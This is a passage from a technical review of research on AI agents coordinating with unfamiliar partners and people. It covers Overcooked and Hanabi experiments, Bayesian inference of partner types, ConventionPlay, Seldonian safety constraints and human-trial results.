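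When help was optional, going from 1 training level to 500 raised the share of agents that reached an exit on new levels from 31% to 81%, and whole teams succeeded up to 79% of the time. When help was necessary, at most 29% of agents got out, and teams succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Practice on many levels can therefore make agents much better at a shared task without teaching them to help each other. However, the agents played with their usual teammates, not strangers, and they rarely learned to help, so the experiment can't show whether varied levels would have made that skill generalize.

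### Habits that fit every layout

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested CEC in a grid game where two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. The goals' positions change from game to game, and some appear only in the test.

CEC agents had no trouble with new goal positions when playing with a familiar partner. Their scores fell with a new partner, and when both the partner and the positions were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents trained on one layout failed whenever the goals moved.

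The contrast with Dual Destination makes sense, because agents that need different squares can often tell from the layout who should take which. When they need the same goal, there may be no obvious choice. Rules like "take the upper goal" and "take the goal nearer to the first player" both work in every layout, so an agent that learns one has no reason to give it up when the layout changes. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the rules their agents used, but the drop with new partners shows that separate runs had learned different ones.

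They found signs of the same thing in Overcooked. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some CEC agents carrying an onion set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. At one spot in Counter Circuit, some turned to the pot and others walked away from it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently eight agents acted in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. Agents trained across kitchens scored 0.299, and the self-play agents used for fictitious co-play, which had trained in one kitchen, scored 0.309. If varied kitchens had led every run to the same general way of working, the first score should be much lower. Different actions don't always clash, so the measure doesn't show how many of these differences would lose a team points.

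### Varying partners and layouts together

Zhang and colleagues' method, *cross-environment co-play* (CECP), uses these differences between CEC agents as training material. It has two stages:

1. Train several CEC agents separately, and keep an early, a middle and a late version of each. Six agents give 18 partners.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, changing both the partner and the environment from game to game.

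If $\mathcal{P}$ is the pool of partners, the second stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J_m(\pi, \pi_p)\right] - \lambda L.$$

The first part is the average score across partners and environments. The second is a penalty for failing to predict what happens next. The agent's network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, $z_t$. From $z_t$ and the agent's own action $a_t$, another part of the network predicts the next state $s_{t+1}$, and the penalty is

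$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

The penalty is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. In Overcooked, the next state follows from the current one and the two cooks' actions. The agent's own action is known, so predicting the next state well requires predicting the partner's action. For example, if the partner is standing at a pot with an onion, the agent has to predict whether the partner will put the onion in.

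CECP had the highest cross-play average in the five standard kitchens, none of which it had trained in, and it also beat CEC in 100 new kitchens. Without the prediction penalty, its cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training. But prediction can't fully explain why CECP succeeded and CEC with E3T failed, because E3T also trains a network to predict the partner. CECP's partners may be better to learn from, since they are trained cooks at several skill levels, while E3T's partners make half their moves at random.

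CECP agents seem to keep track of their partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from $z_t$ whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. It couldn't do this with a CEC agent's network. The CECP agents also adapted to the partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the nearer pot held one onion and the other held two. A CECP agent put its onion in the nearer pot if its partner was skilled, which left one more for the partner to add. If the partner was weak, the agent preferred to fill the other pot so that at least one soup would get cooked. Zhang and colleagues concede that $z_t$ reflects broad skill more than a particular partner's intentions, and that they don't fully understand why prediction helps.

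CECP also uses much more training than CEC. Its six partners take 18 billion steps in total to train, and then the final agent trains for another 3 billion, while a CEC agent gets only 3 billion. CEC was still improving when its training ended, so CECP's lead might shrink if both had equal computing. Extra self-play seems less likely to help CEC in the foraging game, where its agents already did well with familiar partners and lost points only with new ones.

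Earlier papers had tried varying both the kitchen and the partner, although Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had combined the two successfully. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) chose kitchens and partners together and reported good results in unseen kitchens. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) make new partners during training by mixing the agent's current policy with random behaviour, often biased towards certain actions. In the version that also varies the kitchen, the program tries random combinations of partner and kitchen and keeps those where the score varies most from game to game, relative to its average. An agent that always fails or always succeeds with a combination probably has little to learn from it.

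### General norms or broad practice?

Jha and colleagues conclude that training across many environments teaches agents "general norms" that work with different partners. This requires separate training runs to learn the same way of working, or compatible ones. They nearly do in Dual Destination, and the CEC agent that could work with both clockwise and anticlockwise partners is also a good sign. But in the foraging game the runs learned conflicting rules, so varied tasks don't reliably produce shared norms.

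Practice in varied situations could explain much of the agents' success in Overcooked, even if they learned no norms. Gessler and colleagues greatly reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play in three standard kitchens only by starting self-play games from more varied situations. Varying the kitchen also gives an agent practice in more situations. Gessler and colleagues argue that because both cooks can see the whole kitchen, capable agents can each work out a good joint plan from the current state, and they fail only if their plans clash immediately. Neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with single-kitchen agents trained from more varied starting situations. That comparison would show how much of CEC's advantage comes from changing the task itself.

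Together, the two papers support a narrower claim. Varied tasks teach an agent to do its job in kitchens with different layouts, which it must be able to do before it can help anyone in a new one. This can be enough to work with a new partner if it is fairly clear how to divide the work. If several choices are equally good, agents still benefit from practice with partners who choose differently.

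*OvercookedV2* would be a harder test, and Zhang and colleagues suggest newer kitchens like it for future work. In *OvercookedV2*, one cook may have to tell the other which soup to make. Two CEC agents could agree that an onion on the counter means "onion soup", or that it means "anything but onion soup", and either code would work in every kitchen they trained in.

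## Can an agent work out an unknown partner during play?

If an onion on the counter can mean only "onion soup" or "anything but onion soup", a cook can tell after one failed delivery which code the partner uses, and can read every later onion correctly. The two cooks can therefore coordinate without having learned the same code in training, as long as one of them recognises the other's code and knows how to respond.

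In most work on ad hoc teamwork, the agent tries to work out its partner during play. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues introduced the problem in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010) with the example of a bicycle accident. Strangers in a park rush to help an injured cyclist. Somebody should call an ambulance, somebody should check the victim's breathing, and somebody should look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. Stone and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that could join such a team.

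They also proposed a test for comparing two agents as teammates. The tester draws a capable team from a pool, replaces a random member with the first agent and records the team's score, then does the same with the second agent in that place. The agent with the higher total score over many teams is the better teammate.

Stone and colleagues compare a good newcomer to someone with a toolbox, who has a tool for each class of teammate and a way to tell which class is present. Mirsky and colleagues split the work into four subtasks: representing what the agent knows about the task and its likely teammates, modelling its actual teammates, choosing actions, and adapting to new information. Sometimes the agent must also identify the task. One method scores each candidate task by how inefficient the teammate's behaviour would be if that were the task. For example, a cook who walks past the onions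 to fetch a tomato is probably not making onion soup.

### Updating beliefs about types

The classic method starts with a list of *types*, each a complete rule for how a partner might behave. An expert can write them, or a program can learn them from past games. The agent gives each type $\theta$ a starting probability $P(\theta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the partner's actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

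$$P(\theta \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\prod_{t}\pi_{\theta'}(a_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that a partner of type $\theta$ would have taken the action that the agent saw at time $t$.

Take a footballer whose new teammate either "passes left" or "passes right", and is true to type 90% of the time. The footballer starts with even odds and sees one pass to the left. The probability of "passes left" becomes

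$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.90.$$

A second pass to the left raises it to $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 0.988. Each left pass multiplies the odds by nine and each right pass divides them by nine, so one pass each way brings the footballer back to even odds.

The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result, weighting each type by its current probability. After one left pass, the next will go left with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so the footballer should run left. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a planner that also looks ahead to what each action would reveal about the partner. It may choose an action that gives a lower reward now if the partner's reaction will help it choose better later. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of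 possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the partner has one fixed type and the agent's list of possible types includes it, the agent's predictions eventually become correct. In practice, a few observations are often enough if the list contains the true type or a similar one, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017).

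### When the partner fits no type

Now suppose the teammate passes left or right at random. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, so the footballer can't use it to discover that both are wrong. After 100 passes, one direction will be ahead by about eight on average. A lead of eight gives odds of $9^8$, or more than 40 million to one, in favour of a type that the teammate doesn't have. If left is ahead, the footballer is practically certain that the next pass will go left with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.5.

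A wrong type can still be good enough. If the teammate passes left 70% of the time, the footballer will overestimate how often the ball comes left but will still run to the better side. Albrecht and colleagues identify conditions under which an agent can complete its task with inaccurate types. They also give the agent a statistical test of whether a type fits the partner at all. In the random case, a lead of eight means the teammate passed left 54 times, whereas a true "passes left" teammate would do so about 90 times, so such a test would easily reject the type.

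Partners of the same type can also differ. For example, an agent that learned to respond to partners who pass left by training with gentle passers may miss a hard pass, even if it correctly identifies the partner's type. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) argues that most methods don't account for this variation when they train a response to each type.

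The method also adapts slowly when a partner changes type. If the teammate passes left ten times in a row and then becomes a "passes right" player, the footballer must see ten more right passes than left ones to get back to even odds. If the only types are "always left" and "always right", the method fails once the teammate has passed both ways, because both types then have probability zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

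### Learning the types from a pool of partners

Listing partner types by hand is difficult in a game like Overcooked, so newer methods learn the types from a pool of trained partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* groups partners that score well together in cross-play and trains a specialist agent for each group. The title refers to *theory of mind*, the ability to infer what others believe or intend. A network for each group learns to predict which of 44 subgoals a partner is pursuing, such as picking up an onion from the pile, and a general network learns to do this for partners from all groups. During play, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to those of the general network.

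The paper illustrates the advantage with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number and then learns whether he was right. The pair plays 16 rounds, so Bob has time to learn Alice's code. With a small training pool, a single Bob trained with every Alice did about as well as a set of specialists. As the pool grew, the single Bob settled for one general way of playing, and the specialists outperformed him.

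In Overcooked, choosing among specialists matched or beat a single agent in six of seven kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't. When the pool grew from 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit, both approaches improved, but the specialists gained more, so a larger pool may be of limited use to a single agent partly because it doesn't learn to adapt. However, the agent choosing among specialists has to pick one at random until it has seen some of the partner's behaviour.

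*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) sorts partners into types without comparing cross-play scores. One network compresses a stretch of a partner's play into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and another uses the list to predict the partner's next actions. Partners who play alike get similar numbers, and a clustering program uses these numbers to group the partners into types. The prediction network can also act as a partner of any type, so the researchers use it to train a cooperating agent that is told its partner's type in each game.

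With a real partner the agent has to infer the type, and the researchers allow for partners who change. After each update by prediction accuracy, every type gives up a small fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, which the program shares equally among all $K$ types:

$$w_k \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the footballer's belief in "passes right" would never fall below 0.025, no matter how many left passes came first. Two right passes would then raise it to about 0.71, whereas ordinary updating might need ten or more to reach 0.5. The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. The agent without weight-sharing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half.

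They tested the agent with 12 held-out partners in a harder version of Overcooked that had two recipes and time limits. They compared it with two other methods that used the same training pool. One trained a single agent with the pool itself, and the other, GAMMA, trained an agent with generated partners but without type labels.

| Kitchen | Learned types | GAMMA | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
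| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In Forced Coordination, the single agent won with all three training pools the researchers tried. They suggest that there is little to infer there because the division of labour is obvious. Many generated partners are also incompetent, so an agent that trains with them seldom finishes a dish and gets less practice at cooking.

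The researchers claim that with a completely new partner, their agent does no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy it has learned. But the mathematical guarantee is about predicting the partner's actions, and a predictable partner may still need a response that the agent never learned. They acknowledge that the agent can generalise only to partners who behave much like those in its data. In the table above, the training pool and the held-out partners were produced the same way, by training agents with varied extra rewards. The specialist agents were also trained and tested with partners of that kind.

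### Partners who disappear, and teams that change

An agent can't update its beliefs from actions it doesn't see. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (October 2026) restricts each cook's view to a seven-by-seven window around itself. The agent continually estimates where its partner is and what the partner will do next. In training, it learns by comparing these estimates with recordings of the partner's true positions and actions, but during play it has only its own view. It also learns to become less certain of an unseen partner's position as time passes, because the partner could have reached more places.

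With 12 held-out partners, the agent scored 249.0 in the Open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best rival, and 125.8 compared with 77.3 in Ring. In Forced Coordination, its lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was well within the margin of error. When the researchers removed both estimates from the method in the Open kitchen, the score fell to 181.6. With only one of them it was 211.0 or 213.2, so both seem to help. When they blocked the estimates in a trained agent, its score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight.

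In the cyclist's case, helpers may also come and go. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, study teams whose membership changes without notice. An ordinary network expects an input of fixed size, so it can't easily handle three teammates at one moment and five at the next. Rahman and colleagues use *graph neural networks*, which treat each agent as a point in a graph and apply the same calculation however many points there are. Their method, *graph-based policy learning*, has three parts:

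1. One network infers each teammate's type from its behaviour.
2. Another predicts the teammates' next actions.
3. The last estimates how valuable each combination of actions would be for the team.

Together these let the agent estimate the value of its options with whichever teammates are present. It earned significantly more reward than agents trained with standard methods, including when teammates came and went in patterns it hadn't seen in training. Rahman and colleagues also tested several ways of keeping track of teammates out of view. Agents using the methods that best detected hidden teammates didn't earn the most reward, because those methods were worse at representing the rest of the situation and what the teammates were doing.

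### What if the partner is adapting too?

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, both may step aside in the same direction several times because each is adapting to the other. They would get past sooner if one stood still. In principle, a type can include how a partner adapts, since a type's actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. But an agent trained with a frozen pool of partners gets no practice at leading, which means holding its course so that its partner can adapt to it.

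*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains an agent to work out unknown partners by adding adaptable ones to its training pool. Sriraman and colleagues first train partners that each follow one fixed convention, then a second group that can each adapt to some of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both groups. It has no information about which conventions a new partner can follow, so it has to find out during play. They compare this to two strangers trying out languages until they find the best one they share.

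The agent played three test games. In a matching game, two players each choose an action in each of 20 rounds and score when they choose the same one. In a rendezvous game, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and in Task Relay, they build an object in one of five ways. The table shows scores, as a percentage of a reference score, for the version of each game in which every convention has a different value. Fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with frozen partners, represents agents that have learned only to follow.

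| Game | Fictitious co-play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious co-play, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Task Relay | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

ConventionPlay's advantage with adaptable partners is large in Task Relay, but in the matching game another rival, CoMeDi, came close with 48.1. The corridor problem appeared in a version of Task Relay where all five ways of building the object were worth the same. There, an agent based on k-level reasoning scored 87.6 with fixed partners and 8.6 with adaptable ones. Sriraman and colleagues attribute such failures to each player waiting for the other to commit. ConventionPlay scored about 83 with both kinds of partner.

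Two leaders can also coordinate poorly with each other. In an earlier version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues paired ConventionPlay agents with copies of themselves in a matching game with unequal rewards. These pairs reached only 60% of the best possible score, compared with 92% for the k-level agents. In the rendezvous game, the two methods did about equally well.

Whether leading a teammate is worthwhile depends on how much of the game is left. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling levers to score points. The teacher knows the average score of every lever, but the learner can't pull the best one and chooses whichever available lever has the highest average so far. Suppose the best lever gives 10 points, and the learner keeps pulling one that gives 4 because a lever that normally gives 6 once gave only 3. The teacher can pull the neglected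 lever to show that it is better. The team loses 4 points on that turn but gains 2 on each of the learner's later turns, so teaching is worthwhile only if the learner has at least three turns left. *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) develops this problem further.

### When a wrong guess can't be undone

ConventionPlay usually tests a partner for three to six rounds of the matching game before adopting the partner's fixed convention, while most rival agents adopt it within one to three. Each failed test uses up one of the 20 rounds. Sriraman and colleagues report an overall loss of 0 to 5% with fixed partners, although in one version of Task Relay ConventionPlay scored 74.3 and the best rival scored 81.3. They also tested partners that adapt for a limited number of steps and then keep repeating their last action. Even when these partners stopped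 adapting early, the loss stayed within that range.

But poorly matched partners still earn some reward in these games, and in Overcooked a mistake mostly wastes time. In Hanabi, a third misplayed card can reduce the team's score to zero, so a player who tests a partner's hints by playing cards can make only two mistakes before risking that loss.

The footballer's example shows how much caution such a risk can justify. Suppose the footballer loses 1 point for each pass spent watching and must eventually commit to one side permanently. After one pass, the chance of choosing wrongly is 10%. Waiting until one direction leads by two passes takes 2.4 passes on average and cuts that chance to 1.2%. The extra wait loses about 1.4 points, so it is worthwhile if a wrong choice would lose more than about 16. However, this calculation assumes the list of types is right. If a teammate passes at random,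 one direction will still lead by two after four passes on average, and the footballer will commit with the same 98.8% confidence.

Watching a partner may not be enough to identify its type, either. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent stops, the partner refuses to cooperate ever again with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. The agent can learn which type it has only by risking the partnership. If the partner refuses, the probability that it is the less forgiving type rises from 50% to 83%, but by then the agent can no longer use the information. A planner with the right types would take this risk into account. An agent that learns by reinforcement can learn such caution only if some of its training partners are equally unforgiving.

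A designer can avoid live tests by using records of earlier games. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) uses a *Seldonian* method, in which the designer defines unacceptable behaviour and sets the required level of confidence that a policy avoids it. The program takes recorded games, a list of possible teammate types and several candidate policies. It works out which types best explain the teammates' recorded actions and estimates how each candidate would have behaved with them. It then uses the amount and spread of the data to calculate a cautious lower limit on how well each candidate meets the requirement. It returns the highest-scoring candidate that passes, or "No Solution" if none does.

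In a small game where three agents advance only if they all choose the same action, the Seldonian method never picked an unacceptable policy, while a method without its safety check did so 10 to 25% of the time. But in two larger games, the Seldonian method needed about 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned any policy, which rules it out for a first meeting with a stranger.

The guarantee covers only average behaviour, so an approved policy can still cause an occasional disaster. It assumes that the teammates won't change after the recordings and that their choices don't depend on the agent's policy, which excludes the adaptable partners that ConventionPlay is designed to lead. Somebody also has to play the recorded games with those teammates first, so the early mistakes may still happen during data collection.

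## How well do these agents work with people?

Zorzi and colleagues' guarantee does not cover human partners, because people change how they play in response to the agent. This can help the team, since a person may learn to work around the agent's habits, but it also makes a good score harder to interpret.

### The first Overcooked trial

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test the prediction that agents trained only with other agents should cope with people in competitive games but not in cooperative ones. They illustrate it with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if the person also makes the best choice, but the person makes a mistake and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

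For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues trained agents in three ways. One agent trained by self-play, and another trained in a small population whose members played together. The third started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with a clone of human play. Every agent then played with the separate human proxy kept for testing. They also trained an agent with this proxy to find out what score was achievable with it.

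The self-play and population agents did very well with their own partners, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the clone, which imitates people rather than trying to maximise the score. The agent trained with the clone did much better and came closer to the achievable score.

A planning program showed a similar pattern in the two kitchens where it ran fast enough. It worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and planned again. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moves without delay, and people play much more slowly. A planner given the proxy's exact policy did well, but one given the other clone as its model of the partner got stuck in loops. A slightly wrong model of the partner can therefore be worse for a planner than for a trained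 agent.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, so about 20 people played with each type. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy. In some kitchens, it did significantly better with people than people did with each other.

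Carroll and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because people learn and the proxy doesn't. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents would only go one way round and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. People soon work this out, which mostly helps the self-play agents. The agent trained with the clone had less to gain because it was already more flexible. It took the shortest path when carrying a plate, even with someone in the way, but followed the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

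Training with a clone may have helped mainly because a clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent practised in more situations. The clone's resemblance to a human may not have mattered much. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the planner can handle any situation and still did badly with the proxy. But Gessler and colleagues later closed much of the gap between strangers in Overcooked just by adding situations to self-play, so for the trained agents the explanation deserves more weight than Carroll and colleagues gave it in 2019.

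### Later trials

In most later trials, each person plays with several agents, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But people get better at the game as they play, so the researchers randomise the order of the agents.

| Trial | People | Game | Agents per person | Opinions collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Overcooked, five kitchens | One type | None reported |
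| Hu and colleagues | 20 | Hanabi | Two | None reported |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Overcooked, five kitchens | Every type, over 20 games | Preference between the last two partners |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 | Overcooked, two kitchens | Four | Ratings on eight statements |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Overcooked, one of two kitchens | Six | Ratings on seven statements |

Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so Hu and colleagues gave each deck in their trial to two people, one playing with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent. The other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Its teams still lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for the self-play agent. Hu and colleagues also mention an earlier trial in which a hand-written program,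 designed to play well with people, averaged about 15 points. The players were different, so the comparison is loose, but other-play doesn't seem to have done much better than the hand-written program.

In the largest trial, Strouse and colleagues had each participant play 20 one-minute games. The agent trained with fictitious co-play, which uses frozen partners at several skill levels, delivered the most soups on average, and no rival clearly beat it in any kitchen. It did much worse when trained without the early versions of its partners, as it had with the proxy. Like people, it used the two pots almost equally, choosing its favourite 55.5% of the time, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

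Strouse and colleagues argue that training doesn't need human data, because their agent beat one that had trained with a model of human play. But they built that model from half of their five recorded games per kitchen, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16. The trial shows that training with a varied pool of artificial partners can work better than training with a model built from very little human data, but not whether it would still work better against a better model.

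Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi, which trains an agent with a pool of incompatible conventions. In Coordination Ring, teams with CoMeDi served an average of 3.68 soups in 40 seconds, compared with 2.08 for self-play. Teams with an expert human partner served 3.25, so they report that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance. The human figure is a weak benchmark, however, because it comes from a separate group of eight people who played in person with one expert. CoMeDi beat the expert more clearly in Cramped Room, but so did a version trained without mixed play, the step that discourages sabotage. One participant there believed CoMeDi could have reached the same score by itself. If so, the high score there may reflect fast cooking as much as coordination.

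Sarkar and colleagues also checked whether people follow different conventions. They trained a classifier to match situations from the trial to the eight conventions in CoMeDi's pool. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people most often matched the first convention, which ordinary self-play had produced. Three most often matched the eighth and two the third, and nobody followed a single convention throughout. The other conventions therefore seem to have mattered for a minority of players, and for moments when a player switched. However, the situations also depended on CoMeDi's moves, so the counts don't reflect only the people's choices.

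Two trials tested agents trained in many kitchens. Jha and colleagues report that their agents, trained by self-play across varied kitchens, got better ratings than every rival. Their claim of higher scores with people covers only the comparison with population-trained agents.

Zhang and colleagues then tested CECP, which varies both the kitchen and the partner. Each person played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents. CECP had the highest average score, even though four of its five rivals had trained in the test kitchen and it had not. People also rated it the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. The trial did not include E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random partner.

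CECP also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in the games that went well. Skilled players may be easier to predict, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, so this doesn't show that accurate prediction caused the good scores. The agent's internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had with the game.

In all of these trials, the researchers' own method performed best, often against rival agents that they had trained themselves. For example, CoMeDi won the trial run by its inventors but lost to CECP in the one run by Zhang and colleagues. The games were also short. A one-minute game favors an agent that people can work with immediately, but that advantage might disappear over an afternoon, once people have learned the other agents' habits.

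### Why people don't always prefer the agent that scores best

In the trial of fictitious co-play, Strouse and colleagues paid participants ten cents per dish, which gave them a financial reason to favour the more productive partner. The agent trained with a human model and the agents from a co-trained population delivered about the same number of soups, but people clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model.

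The same trial shows a milder mismatch between scores and preferences among the top agents. Fictitious co-play clearly delivered more soups than the agent trained with the human model ($p < 0.001$), but participants' preference for it was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). Part of the reason is that participants stated a preference only after every second game, so Strouse and colleagues had less data on preferences than on scores.

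The team's score doesn't measure how the work was divided. Carroll and colleagues found that their trained agent left most of the hard work to its partner in one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages. An agent that does nearly everything itself can score well while leaving the person little to do. One participant in the trial of CoMeDi liked the low-scoring self-play agent in Cramped Room because it "trusted me more than the others" and waited for them to fetch the plate. Another said that CoMeDi, the top scorer, sometimes broke up a rhythm they had got into. In the trial of fictitious co-play, one participant preferred partners who would accept tomatoes and plates from them, because the participant moved more slowly than the agent.

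Collisions may bother people more than they lower the score. Several participants complained about agents that stood in the way. Stepping aside may take only a second, so the team loses few soups, but having to do it repeatedly is annoying. None of these trials tested how much collisions and the division of work each affected preferences. A stronger test would record blocked moves, each cook's share of the work and people's ratings in the same games. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* does part of this by counting blocked movements and collecting fluency ratings.

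Still, people prefer the higher-scoring agent more often than not. Fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and CECP each had the highest scores and the best overall ratings in their own trials. Asking people for their opinion is most useful when two agents score about the same.

### Conventions that people teach each other

Many experienced Hanabi players have learned a written system of conventions, which adds a further difficulty. Fukushima and Puphal used the convention gap to compare such players with off-belief agents. The convention gap is how much less often played cards fail than would be expected from the literal meaning of the hints.

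The gap was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 agents, which take hints literally, and 21.7 for level-5 agents, the highest level tested. For people, it was 26.2 in 425 two-player games from an online site and 27.6 in a second, non-overlapping set of games from the same site. A larger gap doesn't mean stronger play, since the level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the people in the first set averaged 18.52.

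In the commonest situation, people and agents look alike. When a player plays a card straight after a colour hint about that card, the gap is about 40 points for both. The biggest difference involves hints that point to a *different* card:

| Card played straight after | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a colour hint about that card | 29.0% | 40.9 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
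| a colour hint about another card | 2.64% | 61.3 | 0.28% | 13.7 |
| a rank hint about another card | 1.33% | 41.1 | 0.19% | 10.3 |

Players call one such convention a *finesse*. Suppose no stack has got past 2 and your partner points out a 4 in your hand. The 4 can't be played yet, so under this convention you might infer that the missing 3 is in an agreed position in your hand and play that card, although no hint has touched it. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played an untouched card straight after a colour hint about another card. Based on literal information alone, 69.6% of those cards should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

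These plays are rare, so they can't explain the whole difference between people and agents. When each gap is weighted by its share of plays, hints about other cards account for roughly 2 of the 4.5 points that separate people from level-5 agents. People also get more out of hints they received earlier in the game. But the finesse differs from the other gaps because no level of agent comes close to using it as people do.

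Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to teach an agent to read a hint about one card as information about another. The agent interprets hints using an earlier policy, and if that policy never gave hints this way, the agent has no reason to read them this way. Adding more levels of the same kind of reasoning didn't help.

The people in these games learned their conventions from the site's community, which publishes its system and teaches it to newcomers, so the figures describe trained players and not people in general. This training also lets strangers coordinate. The gap was already 22.1 points among pairs with one recorded game together, whose members appeared in at most two games each, compared with 1.2 for level-1 off-belief agents from separate training runs. The agents can play with strangers because they use almost no conventions, while the people can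 because they all learn the same ones. The strict definition of zero-shot coordination rules out the human solution, but to join this community an agent has to learn its system, from the written rules or from recorded games.

### Can human proxies stand in for people?

Most researchers choose their agents by testing them with proxies instead of people. In Overcooked, these tests have been fairly good at predicting which agent will do best with people. Fictitious co-play, CECP and the agent trained with a clone each did best with a proxy and then with people.

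They are less reliable about the size of a lead, as Carroll and colleagues found, and about the order of the other agents, as in one of the two kitchens where Wang and colleagues compared rankings. The results from Sarkar and colleagues point the same way. Besides people, they paired their agents with a simulated partner, the agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained with a clone. These are the average scores:

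| Agent | Cramped Room, people | Cramped Room, simulated | Coordination Ring, people | Coordination Ring, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 4.91 | 3.68 | 3.43 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 4.28 | 4.46 | 2.48 | 1.81 |
| Pool that rewards different actions | 3.36 | 2.77 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 4.51 | 2.08 | 2.38 |

CoMeDi ranked first with both the simulated partner and people. Self-play ranked second in both kitchens with the simulated partner, but with people it ranked third in one and last in the other. The simulated partner isn't a clone of human play, and with only 25 people the order of the weaker agents is uncertain. Still, the simulation overestimated how well self-play would rank with people, whereas in the 2019 trial self-play agents did better with people than with the proxy. So there is no simple correction for simulated results, such as assuming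 that every agent will do somewhat better with people.

A proxy also has to reproduce the conventions that people use, including the rare ones. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by cloning human play from 1,700 Hanabi games and, for comparison, the play of level-5 agents from the same amount of data. The human clones scored zero in every game they played together, so the researchers paired each clone with a level-5 agent and measured only the clone's plays.

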